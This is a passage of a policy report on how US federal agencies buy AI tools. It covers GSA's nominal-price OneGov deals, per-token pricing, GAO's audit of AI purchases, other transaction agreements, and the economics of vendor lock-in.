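Some of the savings are real, because some agencies would have paid for these tools anyway. GSA's total may not include all of them. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She also said prices would "eventually increase".

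### Why a nearly free tool is easy to adopt

A $1 price changes how an agency decides whether to adopt an AI tool. At OpenAI's $15 monthly license fee, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $1.8 million a year. An official who wants to spend that much has to find the money in the budget, write down what the agency needs, compare offers and defend the choice. At $1, the official doesn't need to request money from the budget office, and the FAR generally lets officials spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes. The official only has to show that there is no strong reason to refuse the tool, rather than that it is the best use of $1.8 million.

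OMB's testing and authorization requirements apply at any price. But a nominal price removes the budget reviews and competitions in which people outside the program can ask whether a tool works and whether another is better. An agency could have tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side for $2.47, but a proper comparison would have taken staff time, and such a low price did not make one necessary.

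For example, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, HHS announced that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep Claude running until the department could hold a competition for AI services. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the justification was questionable.

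The notice doesn't identify the agreement that the new award would continue, so the link to the $1 offer is likely but not certain. If they are linked, the department gave all its staff access to AI, and then planned to start paying for it, before comparing suppliers.

Other pressures to adopt AI predate the discounts. OMB told agencies in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI, and Congress recently provided about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government, according to GAO. The federal chief information officer reported that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, before OneGov existed. The discounts probably had more effect on which products reached employees, and how quickly, than on whether agencies used AI at all.

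Officials who don't adopt AI may not keep it out of the office. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved. An official who offers staff an approved chatbot for $1 can reasonably argue that this is safer than leaving them to find their own.

### Paying for usage instead of seats

Software companies have usually charged per seat, meaning a fixed fee for each person with an account. The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements charge per token, a small chunk of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Longer questions, documents and answers therefore cost more.

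Suppose an agency gives ChatGPT to 1,000 employees. Each month, 900 of them use $2 worth of tokens at list price, and 100 use $200 worth. With the 50 percent discount, the agency pays $130,800 a year, and the 100 heavy users account for 92 percent of it. Seats at $15 a month would cost $180,000, so usage pricing is cheaper. If another 100 employees become heavy users, the usage bill rises to $249,600, while seats still cost $180,000.

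Under seat pricing, the agency pays for idle accounts, and the vendor bears the cost of heavy use. Under usage pricing, the agency pays for heavy use but not for idle accounts. GSA says the new model "scales with actual use", but FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester on how hard it is to budget for. Gartner complained that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester warned that a small group of "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

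The change from per-seat to per-token pricing also affects how agencies manage their staff's use of AI. When an agency pays by the seat, extra use is free, so managers have good reason to encourage it. When it pays by the token, each question draws on a fixed annual budget, and federal law forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has given them. A cautious manager will set a limit for each user or restrict the tool to certain offices. If the limits are crude, they will first affect the people who use AI most, who may also be getting the most from it.

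Pricing also changes vendors' incentives. A company that charges $1 a year loses money every time someone asks a question, while a company paid by the token earns more when answers are longer, much as a consulting firm earns more when a job takes more hours. Competition limits this because an agency with no minimum order can, at least in principle, move its spending to another vendor.

A percentage discount also doesn't keep the price from rising. GSA described the OpenAI agreement as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but if the list price doubled, an agency with a 50% discount would pay the old list price. Officials running GSA's USAi platform told GAO that new versions of models often cost much more, and that they test the models to see whether the improvement is worth the price. GSA also arranged for USAi prices to vary with the complexity of the expected use, so that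 agencies don't pay for an advanced model to answer simple questions.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's audit of AI purchases, which ran from October 2024 to April 2026, is the best source on how agencies bought AI before these deals. The auditors examined four purchases at the Department of Homeland Security, four at the Defense Department, three at the VA and two at GSA. They found candidates for review in the agencies' public inventories of AI uses, news reports and a classified list of more than 200 Defense Department activities.

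For 13 AI purchases, GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. It also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about the department's work on government-wide standards. Because GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover different kinds of AI, contract types and stages of purchase, the sample shows what kinds of problem occur but not how often.

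Agencies had retired three of the 13 tools by the time GAO published. One was the VA's SoKat engine. The other two were FEMA's tools for assessing disaster damage and drafting disaster plans, which Homeland Security officials reported as retired in February 2026.

Some agencies acquired AI without setting out to buy it. The VA ordered medical software that came with AI features, much as GSA got its unrequested maintenance chatbot. GAO calls this a vendor-driven approach, as opposed to an agency-directed one, which starts from a stated need. The vendor-driven approach is faster, and the agency gets new features as soon as the vendor releases them. But a contract for maintenance software may have no terms about AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and of a model becoming less reliable without anyone checking.

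GAO grouped the difficulties that officials described into six areas:

| Area | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Technical experts | Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency struggled to get data scientists for a network-monitoring purchase and fell behind on its tasks |
| Data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state and federal partners because it had not secured the rights when it made the award |
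| Time frames and contract methods | VA leaders said that conventional contracts can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | The VA's standard security terms did not protect veterans' information well enough for a tool that helps assess benefits claims |
| Testing | Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet |
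| Pricing and overall cost | Army officials said buyers often count the cost of training a model and overlook the computing needed to keep it running |

Officials at all five agencies reported difficulties in all six areas. This agreement partly reflects GAO's method, since GAO began with problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then confirmed them with the rest. The evidence is also mostly officials' own accounts, and they may find it easier to blame a slow or disappointing purchase on the rules, the market or a lack of experts than on their own decisions. GAO did not measure how much delay or cost each problem caused.

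Staff on the Maven program found their own solution, awarding small contracts to several companies and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase. Officials at every agency said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies whose purchases it examined require staff to record what they learn and send it to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. GAO also concluded that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best.

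### Time, staff, security and budgets

The VA leaders who spoke of two-year awards said that approvals alone can take up to a year. Anil Chaudhry, who advises the Transportation Department on AI, said in August 2026 that AI models' capabilities double roughly every seven months (Bennet, 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). He was probably referring to measurements of how long a task AI can complete. At that rate, capabilities would grow about elevenfold during a two-year purchase, and the agency would receive a product that fit the market of two years earlier.

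Delay can also save an agency from a bad choice. A senior GSA official compared the AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s and told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, which Google overtook. But a slow award prevents this only by chance. If switching were easy, short contracts would protect an agency better, because it could start at once and switch later.

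The shortage of technical staff holds agencies back because someone has to write the requirement and judge the bids. It can also lead to unplanned adoption, since an office that can't write its own specification for AI may find it easier to accept whatever AI a vendor adds to software the office already uses.

Security reviews are another hurdle, because the official who authorizes an AI system accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. Cloud services usually also go through FedRAMP, a government-wide program that reviews a product's security once so that agencies can reuse the results. The version of Claude in the 2025 offer could handle work at FedRAMP's High level, which covers the most sensitive unclassified data. A small company without that authorization may have a better tool that an agency can't use.

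Annual budgets make it hard for agencies to adopt useful tools quickly. Congress funds most agencies' operations one year at a time, and agencies start planning their requests more than a year in advance. An official who finds a useful tool in March must take money from something else or wait. Suppose the tool costs $1 million this year and would save $1 million in each of the next three. The office pays from this year's budget, but OMB or Congress may respond to the savings by cutting its later budgets. The office would then have the same problem as Rogerson's missile makers, whose prices fell when they became more efficient.

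Budget deadlines can also encourage adoption. An official who still has money in August that expires on September 30 has a reason to spend it quickly, and a software subscription is quick to buy.

The OneGov offers postponed the budget problem for a year. OpenAI's new prices took effect on October 1, the first day of the 2027 fiscal year, but GSA had announced them only on September 10. Agencies had drafted their 2027 budget requests long before that and may have assumed the tool would still cost $1.

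### Who gets the blame and who gets the credit

Suppose a tool for sorting claims has a 90 percent chance of saving the government $2 million and a 10 percent chance of failing in a way that costs it $5 million. On average, the government gains $1.3 million by using the tool. If it works, the pay of the official who approved it stays the same, and the office may lose some of its staff. If it fails, the official may have to explain the decision to an inspector general, a congressional committee and the press. Rejecting the tool is therefore safer for the official, even though it costs the government money on average.

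No study seems to have measured how much this affects AI purchases, but officials evidently think it matters. Chaudhry told a forum of federal technology staff in August 2026 that career employees could take "a little educated risk" without getting in trouble. The reassurance suggests that some employees were afraid to take risks.

In the same remarks, reported by FedScoop, Chaudhry said that the worst thing an employee could do was "not be innovative". When the White House wants agencies to use more AI, an official gets credit for a large rollout immediately, but evidence about whether it helped arrives much later. GSA's announcements report orders placed, employees with access and dollars saved, all of which grow whether or not the tools improve anyone's work.

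Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how the agency uses AI. A general chatbot is visible and popular with political leaders, and its mistakes are spread over thousands of small tasks, where nobody traces them back to the purchase. A system that helps decide benefits claims gets less attention when it works, and wrongly denying one veteran's claim can become a news story. Officials may therefore adopt chatbots too quickly and specialized tools too slowly, even where the specialized tool would save more.

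### What small agencies gain

The main argument for OneGov is that it lets agencies try tools they could not otherwise afford. Much of the cost of buying a tool doesn't depend on how many people will use it. If it takes $100,000 of staff time to write requirements, compare bids and negotiate terms, an agency with 10,000 employees spends $10 per employee and an agency with 200 spends $500, which may be more than the software itself costs. A shared contract spreads most of that work over the whole government.

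Usage pricing without a minimum helps small agencies too. If 200 employees each use $5 worth of tokens a month after the discount, the agency pays $12,000 a year, still low enough to avoid a competition. Stanton made a broader case for buying together in remarks reported by FedScoop, saying that separate purchases weaken the government's bargaining position and leave agencies with different terms for the same product.

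After a year of a cheap trial, an agency can also know how many of its people use a chatbot and for what, which it couldn't learn from planning. It then doesn't have to guess how many seats to buy. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base their renewal prices on this usage and to show agencies the cost behind them. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, credited OneGov with helping the agency "really prove value".

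NASA is a large agency with plenty of engineers, so its experience is weak evidence about a commission with 200 staff. GSA reported more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, but its published totals don't separate small agencies from large ones.

Tillipman objects that agencies pay later, because the bargaining power they have during a trial "will not survive renewal". Evidence from the first renewals is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered substantial discounts without minimum orders, which suggests that competition between them still gives agencies some bargaining power. But both also moved from a nominal price to a bill that grows with use, when many federal employees had come to rely on the tools.

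Small agencies are the least able to judge whether the new bill is worth paying. A shared contract gives them a price and standard terms, but not a data scientist who could check whether the tool does their work correctly.

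## What keeps AI companies out of government contracts, and what is given up to bring them in?

The leading AI developers have plenty of customers outside government, and many smaller firms find federal contract terms too costly to accept. The government has tried to attract both by waiving many of those terms, including several that help officials judge whether a price is fair.

### Why ordinary terms put AI companies off

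When an agency orders something custom-made and can't rely on competition to set the price, it looks at the company's costs. On larger contracts, the company must follow the Cost Accounting Standards, federal rules on how to record costs and assign them to contracts. It may also have to certify its cost data and open its books to government auditors. Companies with only private customers rarely keep accounts this way, because those customers care about the price, not the cost of production.

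Most of the expense doesn't grow with sales. If the accounting system, specialist staff and legal advice cost $1.5 million a year, a contractor with $500 million in federal sales would spend 0.3 percent of those sales on them. A start-up that expects $4 million in federal sales at a 25 percent margin would earn $1 million before these costs and lose $500,000 after them. It would need $6 million in sales to break even.

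A large AI company could afford the accounting but has less to gain from the contract. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The Defense Department signed its first large agreement with the company that month and initially committed just under $2 million, less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

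Government claims on intellectual property are another deterrent. The government's rights in custom software depend largely on who paid for its development. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, in force since February 2026, defines the main levels of rights. Unlimited rights let the government use the software for any purpose and allow anyone else to do the same. Government purpose rights let it share the software with other companies for government work, including competitions for later contracts, but not for commercial use. Restricted rights mostly confine the software to the government's own computers. The government generally gets unlimited rights in software it paid for in full, and restricted rights in software the company developed with its own money.

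A fixed price can leave the company worse off. If it agrees to develop a targeting model for $5 million and spends $8 million, the extra $3 million doesn't count as its own investment under the department's definitions. The government can then claim the same rights to the model as if it had paid for everything. The current push for fixed prices gives AI companies another reason to avoid developing software on government contracts.

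### What AI companies told Andrew Bowne

Bowne, who was a military lawyer, asked companies about these obstacles for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023).

Bowne calls his explanation optimal buyer theory. It draws on social exchange theory, which holds that people and organizations choose the relationships they expect to be most rewarding. The Defense Department therefore has to compete with an AI company's private customers, and he expects it to do better with contracts that are quick, negotiable and open to change as the work proceeds.

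Bowne identified 370 US-based firms whose AI products seemed useful for defense, and 111 of them completed his survey. He then interviewed 15 of the respondents, choosing firms that varied in size, location, funding and experience with the department. About three-quarters of the surveyed firms had a positive opinion of the department as a customer, but they had a much lower opinion of its contracting:

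| Statement | Agreed at least somewhat | Disagreed at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for a defense contract is harder and slower than competing for a commercial one | 88% | 4% |
| Performing a defense contract costs more, other things being equal | 79% | 5% |
| We prefer the commercial contracting process | 70% | 8% |
| Barriers to entering the defense market are low | 4% | 90% |
| We trust the department to use AI ethically | 76% | 8% |
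| We are comfortable with lethal uses of our product | 65% | 11% |

Many interviewees said their companies would not bid on a contract that required following the Cost Accounting Standards. Some had set up a separate federal business to keep the accounting apart, and several start-up executives said a small firm had to choose between the commercial and defense markets. Start-ups also said they could run out of money if an award took longer than six months. A director at a large technology company described a contract that took so long that the promised hardware was out of date before the work began.

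Intellectual property came up more than any other subject in the interviews. Bowne points out that the usual rules fit AI poorly because companies keep retraining their models, which makes it hard to say when development took place. If a company trained a model with its own money and then retrained it on military data at public expense, the company and the government could easily disagree about who owns what.

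The study's main weakness is its sample. Firms chose whether to take part, and those unwilling to work with the military were probably less likely to answer a survey from a military lawyer. Only 23 percent of respondents had never performed a defense contract, so the study mostly records the complaints of firms that entered the market anyway. It can't show how many firms stayed out or which obstacle stopped them. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, since Bowne had begun publishing on them by February 2021.

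Bowne recommends that the department make more use of other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR. His survey supports this only indirectly. When he asked firms whether they would prefer a FAR contract to such an agreement, 14 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed, but he excluded the answers because many respondents probably did not know the difference. He relies instead on the interviews and on how well the agreements match what firms said they wanted. But some interviewees reported that officials had put standard defense clauses into these agreements.

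### How commercial purchasing works

Agencies can avoid most of these terms by buying a product that is already on the market. Officials first research the market, and if they find a product that would meet their need, they order it through a contract that GSA has already negotiated or invite offers under shortened procedures. They compare the price with rival offers or with what other customers pay. They generally accept the seller's usual software license, except where it conflicts with federal law. The seller doesn't have to certify its costs or follow the Cost Accounting Standards.

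Federal law has favored commercial products since 1994, when Congress tried to make contracting easier for companies that sell them, but Bowne's respondents were still complaining about defense contracting more than 25 years later. The FAR overhaul strengthens the preference. GAO reports that the new text generally requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when possible, and to use GSA's schedules and other government-wide contracts in certain circumstances.

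The Defense Department's legal definition of "commercial" software is so broad that a company can sell an agency a "commercial" product that has no other customers. Software qualifies once a company has offered it to the public, even if nobody has bought it. It also qualifies if it will be on sale in time for delivery, or if it needs only minor changes for government use.

### How an other transaction agreement works

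Commercial procedures suit finished products better than new ones. For research, prototypes and follow-on production, the Defense Department can use other transaction agreements, which Congress first authorized in 1989 for the department's advanced research agency. Defense spending on prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

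The best-known AI examples are the agreements that the department signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI that July. Each is worth up to $200 million and is meant to develop "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Officials begin with a problem and invite companies to propose solutions. They don't have to write a detailed specification, and they can judge a demonstration instead of a long written proposal. One start-up told Bowne that it had beaten a major defense contractor after an agency gave the bidders a synthetic data set to work on.

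Next, officials check that the law allows the agreement. The project must count as a prototype, which can include a new military use of commercial technology. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. Usually, a "nontraditional" defense contractor plays a significant part. Otherwise, all the significant participants must be nontraditional contractors or small businesses, industry must share the cost, or a senior official must approve an exception.

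A company of any size counts as nontraditional if it has not worked under full Cost Accounting Standards coverage for the department in the past year. GAO classifies Microsoft as nontraditional in its list of the largest recipients.

The two sides then negotiate terms, including the price, the intellectual property and how either side can end the agreement. The department announced OpenAI's award in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* as a fixed-amount prototype agreement worth $200 million, with $1,999,998 committed at the start and completion expected in July 2026.

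If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can award the production work to the same company without another competition. It can do this through another agreement or a standard FAR contract.

Federal award data compiled by HigherGov, a company that tracks government contracts, show that total commitments under OpenAI's agreement were still about $2 million in March 2026. The department had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The department may have paid OpenAI through other agreements, but the $200 million figure was a poor guide to its spending under this one in the first nine months.

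### What the government gives up

The three ways of buying differ mainly in what officials can find out and what they can insist on:

| | Negotiated contract for a custom product | Commercial purchase | Other transaction agreement for a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for judging the price | The company's costs | Rival offers or other customers' prices | Whatever information the two sides agree on |
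| Cost Accounting Standards | Apply to larger contracts | Generally don't apply | Don't apply unless negotiated |
| Software rights | Depend largely on who paid | Seller's usual license | Negotiated |
| Right to end the deal early | Government only | Government only | Negotiated, and sometimes held by both sides |
| Follow-on production | Usually needs competition or a justification | Usually needs competition or a justification | Can go to the same company without new competition |

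The most obvious thing the government gives up is cost data. A contracting official who had signed a production agreement told GAO that the government would have negotiated a better deal under a FAR contract, because the company would have had to explain its proposed costs. Another official said it is easier to bring in the department's auditors on a FAR contract. These are individual opinions, and GAO did not compare the prices of similar purchases.

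A small prototype agreement can lead to a large contract awarded without competition. The same announcement that reported OpenAI's award included a contract of up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian sailors. The Navy awarded it without competition because it followed a prototype agreement. Its final terms were not yet settled, and part of it was on a time-and-materials basis.

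The public also gets less reliable information about these agreements. The Defense Department told Congress that 48 FAR production contracts had followed from prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were FAR production contracts. Much of the money goes through consortia, groups of companies that share a single agreement, and GAO found that 395 of 2,431 records named the consortium's manager instead of the company doing the work. Federal data list OpenAI's agreement at a potential value of $1,999,999, one percent of the value the department announced.

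Officials also lose some leverage. Under a FAR contract, the government can end the work when it chooses, and the contractor generally can't. Some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which could be a serious problem if a military unit depends on the company's model.

GAO concludes that flexible agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. In its 2026 audit of AI purchases, it noted OMB's advice that agencies may need more transparency when an AI system supports decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that uses a flexible agreement for such a system therefore has to negotiate for information that other contracts would provide automatically.

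The government also gives up these protections on many agreements that bring in few new companies. About 94 percent of the money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional contractors, but the department doesn't know how much of it reached those contractors. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received $8.2 billion directly. These companies already have the accounting systems that the agreements don't require of newcomers.

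Several officials did report benefits, saying the agreements saved months and let them discuss drafts with companies in ways that formal FAR competitions restrict. But according to the department's guide, the agreements are not always faster, since both sides have to negotiate every term. Of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts for production, partly to regain the protections. Many complex weapons aren't ready for production straight after a prototype, so these programs' choice is weaker evidence about software.

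### Can a market price replace an audit?

Supporters of commercial buying argue that the government doesn't need a company's cost data if it pays the market price. A seller with many private customers can't charge much more than its rivals, and it keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs. Rogerson's work on weapons production supports this argument, because cutting costs is less profitable when officials base prices on recorded costs.

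Auditors would also learn less from an AI company's costs than from a missile maker's. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and federal employees account for 1 percent of its use. An auditor could assign $10 million of the training cost to the government, or none of it, since the company would have trained the model anyway. Both answers are defensible, and neither shows whether the government is paying a fair price.

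The market-price argument is strongest for general chatbots, which several companies sell to millions of private users, and much weaker when the government is the only buyer. The Army's vehicle-targeting software, for example, has no obvious private market. Officials could see that $300,000 a vehicle was unaffordable, but without cost data, buyers in that position can't easily tell whether a fair price would be $200,000 or $20,000. Classifying the software as commercial doesn't help them judge the price, because software can meet the legal definition even if no one has bought it.

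An introductory price is also a poor guide to what agencies will pay later. The $1 offers that GSA arranged in 2025 showed only what companies would accept to win users. Cost data could at least have shown how much money the sellers were losing, and therefore how far prices might rise.

The same problem can affect prototypes. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a prototype and charges the government $2 million. If it then wins the production work without competition, it can recover the remaining $8 million by charging an extra $2 million a year for four years. Officials could reduce this risk by asking for production prices while several companies are still competing.

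Keeping several suppliers under agreement also helps. Fortune (2026) reported that a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department ended in the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's contracts in February 2026, and that OpenAI announced a new agreement with the department the same week. The department evidently had an alternative, but it would have had much less choice if only one company could do the work.

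### Dropping the prototype requirement

The Trump administration wants the Defense Department to use these agreements more. In March 2025, the defense secretary made them the default for the department's main software purchasing process. An executive order the next month set a first preference for commercial products and a general preference for these agreements.

Defense use of other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings has not obviously risen since the order. *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), from the market research service GovWin, found no real increase. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) reported steady spending on information technology through other transaction agreements. Those figures include only about six months after the order, and agencies may need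 longer to change how they buy.

Kwastel and Murphy (2026), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper from the nonprofit MITRE, argue that the law is part of the problem because it still ties other transaction agreements to research or prototypes, which makes them awkward for buying a finished product. They propose a new authority for commercial purchases with no prototype and no conditions on which companies can take part. Under their proposal, officials could satisfy the competition requirement by pointing to a "recent and relevant" earlier competition.

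Kwastel and Murphy also want to repeal the department's own regulations, which limit prototype agreements to weapons. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a case about an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims suggested in a footnote that a rival might have won if it had raised this limit.

Repealing an outdated regulation seems reasonable, but dropping the prototype would remove the stage at which officials learn whether a product works. Contracting officials raised this concern with GAO about the FoRGED Act, a similar proposal in Congress. The new authority would also be open to established defense contractors on the same terms as newcomers, although the main reason for giving up the usual protections is to attract newcomers.

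Kwastel and Murphy leave the FAR's own commercial procedures for a separate paper. Those procedures already exempt sellers from the Cost Accounting Standards, and the overhaul is meant to simplify the procedures further. They may be all the department needs to buy a finished AI product that has many private customers.

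## How do agencies become locked in to an AI supplier?

An agency may have several suppliers to choose from when it first buys an AI product and only one realistic option two years later. By then, staff have moved their data into the product and built their work around it, so changing supplier may cost more than paying the current one a higher price. This lock-in is stronger when the switching cost is higher. That one-off cost includes data transfer, retesting, a new security authorization and retraining.

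### The most an incumbent can charge

An agency will put up with a price increase until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. If it knows how many more years it will need the service, the incumbent's ceiling is

highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + switching cost / years remaining

Suppose an agency needs a service for three more years, a rival would charge $7 million a year, and switching would cost $9 million. Leaving would cost $21 million in fees plus $9 million to switch, or $30 million in all, so the incumbent can charge up to $10 million a year before the agency gains by leaving. If the agency cut its switching cost to $3 million, that limit would fall to $8 million a year, and the agency could save up to $6 million over the three years without changing suppliers.

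The formula assumes that the two products are equally good. If the rival's product is worth $1 million a year more to the agency, the ceiling drops by that amount. An incumbent may also charge less than the ceiling to protect its reputation with other agencies.

The agency is more exposed if it renews one year at a time, because each renewal leaves fewer years over which to spread the $9 million. The price ceiling then rises from $10 million in the first year to $11.5 million in the second and $16 million in the third, a total of $37.5 million. An agency that foresaw this would refuse to pay $10 million in the first year unless the supplier also fixed the price for the other two.

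A supplier may therefore sell the first year at a loss. If it expects to collect $3 million a year above its rival's price for three years, it can give up as much as $9 million to win the customer. If its normal price is $7 million, it could sell the first year for $1 and still come out about $2 million ahead.

In principle, competition could protect the agency from this loss. If several companies expected the same future profit, they would give it up in their opening bids by paying the agency $2 million to take the product in the first year. The agency's net cost over four years would then be $28 million, the same as paying $7 million a year. But real offers stop at about zero, and officials who compare only first-year prices can't tell which company will charge the most later.

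Weapons makers have long had a similar opportunity. Operating and support costs are about 70 percent of a weapon's life-cycle cost, according to GAO. *The Right to Repair for the United States Military*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites GAO as reporting that contractors sometimes bid low on purpose to profit from later support work.

Discounts can also loosen lock-in. A newcomer has to offset what customers would spend on switching from an established supplier, and a cheap first year is one way to do it. Google used OneGov to offer a discount on Workspace, its office software, in a market that Microsoft has long dominated. The Transportation Department then gave Google a major contract, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation awards Google major contract after 'OneGov' deal* (2025).

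### How a competition turns into a two-party bargain

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) why competition at the start of a contract may not protect the buyer later. Many firms can bid at first, but the buyer and the winner then invest in things that are worth much less outside their relationship, such as software fitted to the buyer's records or staff who know its procedures. Williamson called this asset specificity. When the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders can't match the winner because they would have to make those investments from scratch. He called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

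Lock-in matters mainly because no contract can cover every change the buyer will want, and each gap lets one side demand better terms from a partner that can't easily leave. Economists call this hold-up, and it can hurt either side. A company that has spent $5 million adapting its model to one agency's files can't sell that work elsewhere, so the agency can push for a lower price by threatening to end the contract. If the incumbent in the example has running costs of $5 million a year, it would rather accept any price above that than lose the customer, so the two sides could settle anywhere between $5 million and $10 million.

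A Navy contract followed this path, though for ordinary cloud computing. In 2021, a small business called G2 Ops won a competition to provide Microsoft cloud services to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship command. In 2025, the command bought directly from Microsoft without a competition and admitted that this risked lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025).

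In NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, officials estimated that moving to another company's cloud would cause a delay of at least 36 months. The command would have to rebuild its system from scratch, get it security-accredited again and pay for two systems in the meantime. Amazon, Google and Oracle, the other eligible companies, confirmed that they could not support the full requirement in its existing configuration or in the time available. This was partly because officials had listed Microsoft's own services by name in the requirement.

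The Navy had some protection on price because officials could compare Microsoft's proposal with the catalog prices in its existing umbrella contract. G2 Ops protested this order and a similar one for Amazon, and GAO rejected both protests in February 2026. Microsoft's order is worth $65 million and Amazon's $76 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026).

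A high switching cost can also be a convenient reason to avoid a competition. According to Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026) in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, the Agriculture Department paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than Google's would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. But in *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021), GAO upheld a protest from a company that had challenged the department's reasons for considering only Microsoft. Officials who would rather stay with a supplier may overestimate the cost of leaving, so someone else should check their estimate.

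### What ties an agency to an AI system

Agencies can become locked in to AI in more ways than to office software, and some of these forms of dependence grow with use. Bright and colleagues, who include a Navy technology chief and staff of a software company, distinguish dependence on a platform, on data formats, on a model and on staff expertise. Security rules and testing increase all four.

**Data** can be hard to move even when the agency owns it. An AI product typically converts documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, to search them by meaning, and one company's model can't use another's embeddings. The agency may get its original files back without the labels, links and access rules that staff added. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) describes a contractor that moved an agency's data into a vendor's cloud and required the agency to pay to regain ownership when the contract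 ended.

**Fine-tuned models and prompts** contain much of what an agency has learned about its own work. Fine-tuning means training a model further on the agency's examples. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the agency usually can't move the fine-tuned model to another vendor. Prompts, the written instructions that staff give a model, are easy to copy, but staff have to rewrite and check them for a new model, which may respond differently.

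**Agent workflows** can deepen lock-in. An agent might search a database, compare the results with a map and draft a report, and each step relies on how one model behaves and how one platform connects to other software. In 2026, the Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers faced losing agents they had made to sift large amounts of data.

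Security authorization can temporarily rule out a supplier's rivals. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. In February 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were in use only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it would take months, and officials may speed up the process for a product they badly want. Until a rival is authorized, the agency has no alternative, and only the price already in its contract protects it from having to pay more.

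**Retesting** adds less to the cost of switching than it seems to. An agency that tested one model on its own cases has to test the next one too, but vendors replace their models often, and an agency should test each new version even if it stays with the same company. Switching when a new version comes out adds little to the cost of testing, so officials who want to compare suppliers should do it then.

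The cost of changing **staff habits** is the hardest to estimate. Users learn a model's quirks and which of its answers to double-check, and that knowledge doesn't transfer to another model. One contractor told Reuters that the department's technical staff disliked the removal order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some employees went back to doing Claude's tasks by hand in Excel, while others delayed the change, hoping the order would be lifted.

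Most of these people spoke anonymously, and contractors who had built products on Claude had reasons to stress the difficulty of replacing it. Their reluctance to switch was also partly about quality, since several considered Claude better than its rivals. An official told Axios that replacing it quickly would be difficult because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an agency is locked in or stays with a supplier because its product is better.

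### What missing data rights cost on weapons

Government lock-in is best documented in weapons programs. To repair a weapon, or hire someone other than its maker to repair it, the military needs the drawings and manuals and the legal right to use them. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armored vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine, and found that all five programs relied on single suppliers for some maintenance because they lacked the data or the rights to use it.

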